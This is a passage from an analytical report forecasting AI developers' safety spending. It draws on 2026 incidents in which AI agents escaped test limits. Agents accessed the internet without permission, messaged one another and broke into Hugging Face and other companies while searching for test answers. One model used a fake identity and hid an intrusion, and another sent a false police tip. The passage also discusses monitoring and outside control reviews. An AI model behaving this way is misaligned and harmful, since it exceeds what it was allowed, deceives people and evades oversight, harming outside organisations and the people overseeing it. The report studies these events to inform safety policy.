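The Future of Life Institute's grades are an even less direct measure of spending. Seven experts judged nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, and they failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Ten of the 37 indicators concern what companies tell the public, and only two concern how much they do for safety research, inside or outside the company. A developer can therefore improve its grade by publishing more about itself, without spending more on safety beyond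 the cost of writing the documents.

The index's panel found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, so it would be wrong to estimate every developer's spending from Anthropic's share. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Keeping such a promise could cost a developer more than its whole safety budget in delayed products and lost customers, but none of this would appear as safety spending.

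### Governments and donors

Donors also pay for AI safety research. Their money may do more per dollar than a developer's, because it can pay for researchers who are free to criticise the companies. But donors do not face the pressure from lawsuits, customers and shareholders that pushes a firm to spend more after a breach, so the security evidence is little help in predicting how they would respond to an incident.

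The forecast's starting level covers only developers because government spending is harder to include. Stanford HAI reports that more countries now have government-backed AI safety or security institutes, but the number of institutes is a poor measure of spending because an institute can be a large laboratory or a few officials in a ministry.

### Growth in dollars and growth in share

A developer's safety spending can rise even as safety's share of its total spending falls. Suppose its research budget grows from $5 billion to $20 billion in a year and safety's share drops from 8% to 4%. Safety spending doubles, from $400 million to $800 million. The company could accurately be described as halving its commitment to safety or doubling its safety budget, depending on whether the share or the dollar amount is used.

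Total spending has grown very fast. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If safety had kept a constant share of a budget growing that fast, safety spending would have quadrupled every year.

Safety's share of spending is unlikely to stay constant, though. Most of the extra money went to computing power, which safety research needs less of, and Finke's study suggests the share is falling at Anthropic. OpenAI's share of publications rose, so the decline may not be general. If total spending grows three- or fourfold a year and safety's share halves, safety spending grows by 50% to 100%. The halving is an assumption, since Anthropic's 6% is a single measurement, not a trend.

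Growth at that pace cannot last long. If Anthropic's computing bill quadrupled every year for three more years, it would rise from $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion, more than three times all the computing commitments that Mowshowitz reports. Hiring also limits growth, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and take years to train. The forecast therefore uses a growth rate near the bottom of the recent range.

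Organisations that mostly use AI rather than develop it are a rough guide to the lowest plausible growth rate for developers' safety spending. Stanford HAI reports that AI governance roles at these organisations grew by 17% in 2025, and that 48% of the organisations named budget limits as an obstacle to responsible AI. Developers' research budgets are growing much faster than 17% a year, so their safety spending would probably grow by at least 20% a year even if its share kept falling. The highest plausible rate, 150% a year, would require total spending to multiply by 2.5 each year with no fall in safety's share.

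### The starting level for the forecast

A reasonable central estimate for Anthropic's safety share is 5%. The 6% figure for computing power is conservative, but the headcount evidence suggests a lower share. At 5%, the company spends about $1 billion a year on safety. Shares between 1% and 10% give a range of $0.2 billion to $2 billion.

The other leading developers together have a much larger research budget than Anthropic but probably devote a smaller share of it to safety. The forecast assumes that together they spend as much on safety as Anthropic does, and at most three times as much. This assumption is a judgement and the weakest step in the estimate.

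The forecast therefore starts from an estimate that developers spend $2 billion a year on AI safety in mid-2026 (range $0.4 billion to $8 billion). Without another salient incident, it projects that this spending will grow by an average of 60% a year over the next three years (range 20% to 150%), reaching about $8 billion. The security evidence suggests that a salient incident would raise spending by 25%, which is less than six months of growth at the 60% rate.

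## What changed after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and by the end of September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed intrusions by their own models. OpenAI paused some of its training, mostly for two weeks or less, and expanded its monitoring, which it was still doing in November. No developer appears to have published how much it added to its safety budget. Forecasters can only infer OpenAI's increase from what it has said about its computing power, and that increase could be anywhere from 10% to 100% of its earlier safety spending.

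### The incidents

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an AI system acting on its own had attacked it (AI Safety Newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and they searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI later found that its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had entered four more services.

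ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) says that within days Anthropic reported three attacks by its models, and that the targets hadn't noticed any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tricked people with a fake identity, broken into a system and tried to conceal it. Meta disclosed an intrusion a day later. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Of the cases known by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved an escape from a closed test. In the others, the testers had given the model internet access, sometimes by mistake.

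The incidents caused little known damage, but they count as salient because of the attention they drew. OpenAI kept searching its records, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched as well as how often its agents misbehaved.

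### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of the problem about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the hacking tests. It says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

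OpenAI made limited repairs after these near misses and stopped training only when another company had been harmed and the press was paying attention. This fits the attention explanation better than the changed-beliefs one, although the people in charge may never have had the information they needed to change their beliefs.

OpenAI reacted very differently to a small incident in September. On the 20th an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and, about five days later, paused all training of its most capable models. Unauthorised internet access in May had not led to a pause, so the July attack seems to have lowered the company's threshold for stopping.

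By September, the models were also more capable and OpenAI was under more political pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In its own report, OpenAI gives the incident of 20 September as the reason for the pause.

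### The responses, from cheapest to most durable

| Response | Cost to the developer | How easily undone | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a slowdown | Almost none | At once | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both made one by late September |
| Delayed release | Lost sales | At once | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Paused training | Delay, perhaps idle chips | At once | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October |
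| Outside evaluators | Staff time, bad publicity | When the agreement ends | METR and Redwood Research published findings in August and October |
| Staff moved to safety | Delay to other projects | Within weeks | OpenAI has given no number |
| Wider monitoring | About 20% of the computing power it watches | Easily, but staff would notice | All of OpenAI's internal tool use by November |
| Rebuilt research systems | Large engineering effort | With difficulty | OpenAI was still moving work to them in August |

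The public statements are poor evidence of what developers would pay for. In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). By late September, Anthropic's chief executive had joined OpenAI's in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in early September that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). OpenAI released its new model, Astra, at about the same time.

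OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, adds that the model had failed internal tests of whether it behaves as intended. The delay was a bigger sacrifice than a public statement would have been, but it lasted only weeks, since customers got the next version in November.

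The training pauses overlapped, and each covered different work. Several covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success.

| What OpenAI stopped | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Just after the attack | OpenAI restored a limited version "fairly quickly" |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | July or August | Two weeks later |
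| Many Astra and hacking-related workloads | By August | Many still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | Still on hold on 26 August |
| All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | About 25 September | Training resumed on 1 October |

The details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It is unclear whether the October restart included the largest run. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that work on customer products continued during the summer pause and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

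The cost of a pause does not appear as safety spending, and it depends on whether the chips are used for other work. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing and pauses work that normally uses a tenth of that computing. If those chips sit idle for two weeks, the pause wastes about $150 million. If the developer uses them for other research, the pause only delays the original work.

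OpenAI also let outsiders examine its failures. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their own report on 26 August. In October they reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that they had found in an earlier pilot review. According to Reuters, OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such reviews cost little compared with a training run and can show whether the more expensive safeguards work.

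OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but doesn't say how many. Moving people raises safety spending as defined here even if the company hires nobody, because it now pays them for safety work. Reassignment is also easier to reverse than hiring, since the engineers can return to their old projects.

### What the added monitoring may cost

The only dollar estimate is for the investigation of the attack. According to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had used 3 million hours of chip time on it by early August, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini suggests about $7 million as a safe guess and adds that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. If OpenAI spent $500 million a year on safety before July, half of what the forecast assumes for all leading developers other than Anthropic, the investigation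 added 1% to 3% to that.

Compensation could cost much more than the investigation. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Such a payment would make an incident more expensive for OpenAI, but it would not be safety spending.

Monitoring is probably the largest continuing cost. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests. By 18 August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. On 18 November it said it monitored most internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security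 incident*.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of both. Monitoring therefore adds less than 20% to OpenAI's total computing. If the monitored inference were a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2%.

OpenAI has not said how much more inference it now monitors, so the table below compares three assumed amounts with the assumed safety budget of $500 million.

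| Newly monitored inference per year | Cost of monitoring it | Increase in safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| $250m | $50m | 10% |
| $1,000m | $200m | 40% |
| $2,500m | $500m | 100% |

None of these amounts is implausible. If OpenAI's computing bill is close to the $40 billion a year that Josh You estimates for Anthropic, the largest is only about 6% of it. Security breaches suggest a 25% increase after a salient incident, and that would require only $625 million of newly monitored inference.

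The table leaves out the redirected staff and the rebuilt research systems. Both count as AI safety spending, because OpenAI is trying to keep its models from harming outsiders. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount.

The attack did not cause all of this increase. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy, which had committed it to pause development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company has a reason to present its response as planned, but the finding about Astra was also a cause, because OpenAI added a monitoring requirement for Astra as soon as it reached that conclusion. If the attack accounts for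 half of the middle figure in the table, it raised safety spending by 20%.

### Evidence against a lasting change

OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after deciding it might be critically dangerous. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but a month is a short delay for a company that says it has changed its priorities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to revise its safety policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the bigger test is whether the revision makes the emergency safeguards permanent.

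On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three rejected that account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

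These statements don't settle whether OpenAI was punishing contact with evaluators it had invited in, as Korbak's account implies, or enforcing a confidentiality rule that any company might have. According to Huxiu, Altman told his interviewer that he supports outside testing as long as testers respect confidentiality. The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Discouraging disagreement would matter more than losing three people, because an internal team gave the early warnings in May.

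There is less to measure at other developers. Anthropic found its first three attacks when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. This is a clear case of spillover, though the search probably cost little. Anthropic also said it was changing its training after one of its models sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Neither step shows how much its safety budget rose.

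### Share prices and Anthropic's flotation

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July, so an event study of their disclosures is impossible. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were publicly traded, but no event study of their disclosures seems to exist. A study of only two firms could not detect a loss as small as the 0.8% that follows an average publicised breach.

Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The base offering came to about $81 billion, roughly forty times the annual safety spending assumed in the forecast for all leading developers combined. The price rose 17% on the first day and fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

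Investors were willing to buy shares in a company whose models had broken into other firms' systems. Without the incidents, they might have paid more, or they might have paid less if they think regulation will favour a company known for safety. An effect of 1% or 2% is too small to detect in a share price that can swing this much in two weeks.

Shareholders also have little power to change Anthropic's safety budget. According to Anthropic's filing, a company of its co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects a majority of the directors. Investors may put more pressure on OpenAI. It was preparing its own IPO in August, and Forlini expected its handling of the attack to affect the initial share price.

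### Congress and the European Commission

Congress had passed none of the main bills by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models accidentally harm third parties.

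That liability would probably affect budgets most, because the developer would bear losses that now fall on companies like Hugging Face. The effect would not come soon, since most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the draft on the first anniversary of the attack, those measures would start in January 2029, two and a half years after the attack. That is slightly longer than the forecast's two-year lag, which is based on security laws.

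Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development. Their bill has not become law either. President Trump agreed with China's president in September to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. Several ambitious bills in five months show that legislators noticed the incidents, but they are weak evidence that a binding rule will follow, because Congress often held hearings on data breaches without passing a general law.

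The European Commission can act without a new law. Since 2 August it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the companies' tests fall under a research exemption, so an investigation may end without a penalty.

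The possible fines are large compared with safety budgets. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) puts yearly revenue, at September's pace, at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. A fine of 3 per cent would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic. Each amount is more than the forecast assumes either company spends on safety in a year, so even a small chance of the maximum fine could justify a noticeable increase in safety spending.

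### Security spending by possible victims

Companies that AI agents might attack also spent more on security in 2026, but the rise began before July. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that demand for security workers in the G7 countries grew 9.5% year on year in the six months to March, after growing 6.8% in the previous half-year. In the United States, security job advertisements rose 11% in the first quarter, according to The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era?*, reprinted from the New York Times.

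Some of the hiring may be a response to an incident Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which spies used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign. Companies were also already worried about flaws in code written by AI when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, in April. Recruiters told the New York Times that requests for technical security executives became more frequent after that announcement. Mythos is a common explanation for the rush, but it cannot explain figures that end in March.

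The Mythos announcement seems to have changed what companies bought later in the spring. Dotan and colleagues cite a report in The Information that security budgets were moving from older software to AI tools, and that the announcement had prompted the rush. In the IBM survey from May, most organisations planned to spend more after learning what new models could do. Together, the report and the survey suggest that news about a capability can raise spending before anyone has used it in a major attack.

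There is little evidence so far that the July attacks raised security spending. Al Bawaba's *Recent AI hacks boost spending on cybersecurity* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that spending will grow 12.5% in 2026, to $240 billion. That implies $213 billion for 2025, which matches the total in the forecast Gartner published in 2025. The 12.5% therefore probably comes from that same forecast, made about a year before the attacks.

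Better AI tools can also make security cheaper. Modal, a cloud company, hosted one of the applications that OpenAI's agents entered. Its co-founder says it now uses AI models to do some of the work of expensive outside consultants. The co-founder of another start-up says continuous monitoring has become cheap enough to be worth buying. A third founder says many of the flaws these tools repair are in older systems. Dotan and colleagues infer from this that demand could drop once companies have repaired those flaws.

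None of this money is AI safety spending. Some of it goes to AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools for defending against hackers. An incident that frightens other companies can therefore raise a developer's income while also giving it a reason to make its own models safer.

### Why there is no comparison group

A difference-in-differences study would need developers unaffected by the incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google had their own within weeks, and all of them knew about OpenAI's. Smaller developers such as Mistral may have had none, but their models are less powerful and their budgets much smaller, so their spending is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have spent without an incident. The attack's effect on OpenAI's spending is also hard to isolate because the company's conclusion about Astra came less than three weeks after it disclosed the attack, and its spending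 was already growing very quickly.

The closest thing to a comparison is OpenAI before and after July. It tolerated unauthorised internet access in May but stopped training over it in September. A developer can reverse some responses faster than others. The September pause ended within a week, while the monitoring introduced in August had expanded to cover more of OpenAI's work by November. Four months is too short to estimate a half-life for these responses.

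The forecast still predicts, based on security breaches, that a developer's safety spending will rise 25% after it has a salient incident. The range widens from 10–45% to 10–100% because monitoring alone could double a safety budget. The predicted rise now starts about one month after the incident instead of three, because OpenAI announced its main changes four weeks after admitting its part in the attack.

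## How far AI incidents resemble security breaches

A breached firm is the victim of an attack, but in the AI incidents of 2026 the developers' own models attacked other companies. Most of the forecast's figures for response size, persistence and spillover come from breached firms, so those figures could be too high or too low for AI developers.

### Who bears the harm

A developer has less reason to increase safety spending after an incident if other people suffer the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users, such as bad advice from a model, from accidents that harm outsiders, such as a model reproducing someone's copyrighted work. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outsider and left OpenAI's customers unaffected.

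Jardine, Leverett and Geer, in *Hezah! Ransomware*, tested whether bearing the losses from an incident changes people's security plans. In 2020 they surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how much money, time and effort they intended to put into security. People who had suffered a ransomware attack, and so had to pay or lose their files, scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than similar people with no incident. For people whose records had leaked in a data breach, the difference was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero.

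Only 93 respondents had suffered ransomware alone, and the survey recorded intentions rather than purchases. The data breach victims could not have protected a company's database by buying better security for themselves, so their answers may reflect a lack of control as much as who bore the harm. An AI developer, by contrast, controls its models. The study therefore supports expecting a smaller response when outsiders bear the harm, but it can't show how much smaller.

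As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of outsiders materially affected by its conduct, but its directors still decide how much to spend on safety.

### Whether customers leave

Customers can leave a shop after a card theft, and Kamiya and colleagues found some evidence that sales growth slows after such breaches. AI customers seem to have reacted little to the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, when most of the intrusions became public. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, Anthropic lost business to OpenAI, whose models had caused the most publicised attack.

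One quarter is weak evidence, especially since customers who wanted to avoid developers with an incident had few good alternatives. Some users do respond to a company's principles. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But downloading an app takes little effort, and these downloads followed a public stand rather than an accident. Developers probably have less to fear from departing customers than breached retailers do, which should make their spending response smaller.

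### Whether disclosure is compulsory

American states require firms to report breaches of personal data, but the main reporting law for AI incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. That law, California's SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, and that a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

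California legislators chose this narrow scope. Their amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Legislature. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. Arnold and Llerena argue in Lawfare that the attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

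Weak disclosure rules reduce the number of incidents that become salient. The forecast starts once an incident is public, when these rules matter less, so they don't change the size of the response. They could reduce spillover by keeping rivals from learning what went wrong, but in this case rivals could read detailed accounts from OpenAI and outside investigators.

### How few developers there are

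Spillover should be greater in AI because there are few developers. Many of the rivals in the security studies probably had little in common with the breached firm. The leading AI developers build similar models and test them in similar ways, so a failure at one gives the others good reason to check their own systems, as Anthropic did in July.

Other industries with few operators and a shared danger have reacted strongly to one member's accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a joint institute within the year to inspect each other's plants. Airlines also become safer after other airlines' accidents, as the study of near misses below shows. But both industries had powerful safety regulators, which AI developers lack, and AI developers may also win business from a rival in trouble. A spillover ratio of 25%, with a range of zero to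 50%, therefore seems more reasonable than the 15% taken from security.

### Competition to release first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a limited disaster would not slow a race between developers. Suppose coming first is worth $100 billion, coming second is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost each developer $50 billion, coming first is worth $95 billion on average and coming second is worth −$5 billion. If a limited disaster convinces both developers that the catastrophe would cost each of them $200 billion, those values fall to $80 billion and −$20 billion, but coming first is still worth $100 billion more than coming second.

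The accident can even speed up the race if each developer trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. For a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it wins and 15% if its rival wins, the same change in beliefs widens the gap from $105 billion to $120 billion.

These results depend on the disaster hurting both developers equally. If it hurt only the responsible developer, the first change in beliefs would shrink the gap from $95 billion to $80 billion. The July attack was closer to this case, because OpenAI had to stop some of its training while its rivals carried on. According to the paper itself, an accident could work by leading governments to impose liability.

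The developers' behaviour suggests that competition limits delays more than it limits spending. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. In the week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, its chief executive was in Washington to push for a quick release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

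Delaying a release can also cost an AI company more than raising its safety budget. OpenAI's revenue of more than $40 billion a year is about $770 million a week. If each week of delay costs it a tenth of that, a two-week delay costs about $150 million. Raising the assumed $500 million safety budget by 25% costs $125 million a year. Competition should therefore reduce the spending response to an incident only slightly, even if it makes long pauses unlikely.

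### Whether safety work improves the product

Most security spending prevents losses but doesn't make the product better. Some AI safety work does both, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Spending that brings in revenue is harder to cut, so increases in this kind of safety spending should last longer. But the developer might have paid for the work even without an incident, in which case it belongs in the baseline.

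Safety work can also let a developer release something more dangerous. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) compares it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. The chalk lets her climb higher, so the fall is worse. The conclusion depends on the fall being certain, which many safety researchers would reject. But safeguards did help OpenAI release Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. So higher spending after an incident doesn't necessarily lower risk.

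### Whether a known fix can be bought

A breached firm can buy many of the protections it lacks, and so can an AI developer whose models escaped through an ordinary security hole. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the same remedies for the Hugging Face attack as for a human intruder: giving each program only the access it needs, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and monitoring the accounts that software uses.

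No vendor sells a fix for a model's tendency to break rules in pursuit of a goal. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts AI with spaceflight. It is a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers understand their models far less well than those engineers understood their spacecraft.

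Research on a problem with no known solution starts slowly, because experienced researchers are scarce, and has no obvious end. Spending should therefore rise less in the first year after an incident but stay elevated for longer. OpenAI's first large response was monitoring, which it could expand within weeks, so its spending rose quickly even without a complete fix.

### Whether the worst case allows a second try

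All the firms in the security studies survived their breaches long enough for researchers to record how they responded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a failure involving a sufficiently powerful AI system would leave nobody to learn from it. If they are right, a developer should spend heavily before any accident, and its response to small incidents is weak evidence of whether it spends enough.

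Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, which weakens their incentive to prevent a disaster. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, its owners can lose at most a tenth of the total. The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a reason to care about AI safety spending, but it does not clearly change how a developer reacts to an accident that everyone survives, so the forecast makes no adjustment for it.

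### The debate over warning shots

A warning shot is a limited accident that prompts serious action before a much worse one. OpenAI used the phrase to describe the July attack, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*.

The case for expecting warning shots to work is that many influential people say they are waiting for evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* credits Christiano (2019) with the view that a limited disaster would lead developers to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much more significant action may eventually be justified, but that it depends on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". If he and others mean this, a clear accident should change what they do. Chernobyl is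 the best precedent. Within five months of the 1986 explosion, governments had agreed on two treaties about nuclear accidents.

The record of security breaches supports a modest version of this argument. Firms increased security hiring more after widely covered breaches, and pipeline operators faced new rules within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. But a 25% budget increase falls well short of putting safety ahead of speed, and most large breaches led to no general law.

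*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which calls for an immediate halt to work on more capable AI, makes the most detailed case against waiting for a warning shot. It argues that an accident works as a warning only if it comes early enough, is vivid, sudden and surprising, and leads people to blame AI and turn against further development. Attacks that get slightly worse each time may never cause alarm, because people adapt to them. The essay compares the Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused queues for petrol, with a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little impression outside the security community. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical severity. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a weak warning.

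People may also disagree about what an incident shows. The essayist Gwern writes that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because others can call the same event an easily fixed bug. Elmore, in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, expects most potential warning shots to be confusing. She argues that an accident persuades people only if they already know what evidence would show that AI is dangerous and can recognise it quickly.

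The evidence is mixed on whether responses shrink when incidents repeat. Dewan and Ali found that investors punished a firm's first breach more than later ones. But American communities that flooded again bought as much extra insurance as they had the first time, and OpenAI reacted more strongly to unauthorised internet access in September than it had in May.

**Some commentators blame ordinary security lapses.** Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the models had in effect shown that their developers "didn't build a secure enough sandbox". Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety concluded more generally that developers do not know how to make such strong models safe. The security firm Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, is more worried by the lack of monitoring than by the models' ability to carry out an attack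 on their own.

Managers can blame most security breaches on an ordinary lapse, yet breached firms still seem to spend about 15% more on security. After an AI incident, the explanation probably affects what the developer buys. A developer that blames its test environment will pay for stronger barriers and monitoring, while one that blames the model's behaviour will also pay for research. Both count as AI safety spending, but barriers cost less to maintain once they are built, so the increase in spending should be less persistent when the developer blames the test environment.

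**The response targets the last accident.** Airlines pay more attention to risks that have already caused accidents than to ones that might, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). If AI developers do the same, they will get better at stopping hacking during tests and may neglect other dangers. Research on security breaches partly supports this pattern. Shaikh and Siponen attribute small responses to firms repairing only the fault behind the latest breach. However, the attacked firms that Hajizada and colleagues studied bought products for more security functions, which suggests that some looked beyond the original weakness.

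Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. If a developer raised safety spending by 25% after an accident, as the forecast assumes, people who want a halt to AI development would still say the warning had failed.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. The attack on Hugging Face did real harm to the company, but it was closer to a near miss for everybody else, because the same models could have attacked a hospital.

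The same near miss can be evidence of danger or of safety. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the workplace health association AIHA, describes how researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, where people believe good defences prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where they believe luck did. People more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count them as successes and so feel safer.

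In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare individual American airlines with themselves over time. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines learned from fires on board and ice on the wings but paid little attention to aircraft rolling on the runway when they should have been stationary. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* says that airlines learn from an event only if it fits a category they recognise and that category has caused accidents before.

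Some of the improvement after an airline's own accident may be chance, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next, whatever it does. That can't easily explain why airlines also improved after other airlines' accidents. The study measures safety rather than spending, so it shows which events airlines respond to but not how much they spend in response.

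Georgetown University also describes how a risky habit can come to seem normal. Pilots had often made steep, fast landings at Burbank in California without trouble, and each one had looked like proof that the method worked. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landing this way crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the airline findings. Unauthorised internet access looked harmless in May, but by September incidents of that kind had caused harm, and OpenAI stopped training. A forecaster should therefore expect almost no extra spending after a near miss that looks harmless, and a normal response after one that resembles a past accident. If the new monitoring catches the next escape, managers may take it as proof that their defences are sufficient, and the extra spending would then persist for less time.

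### Adjustments for the forecast

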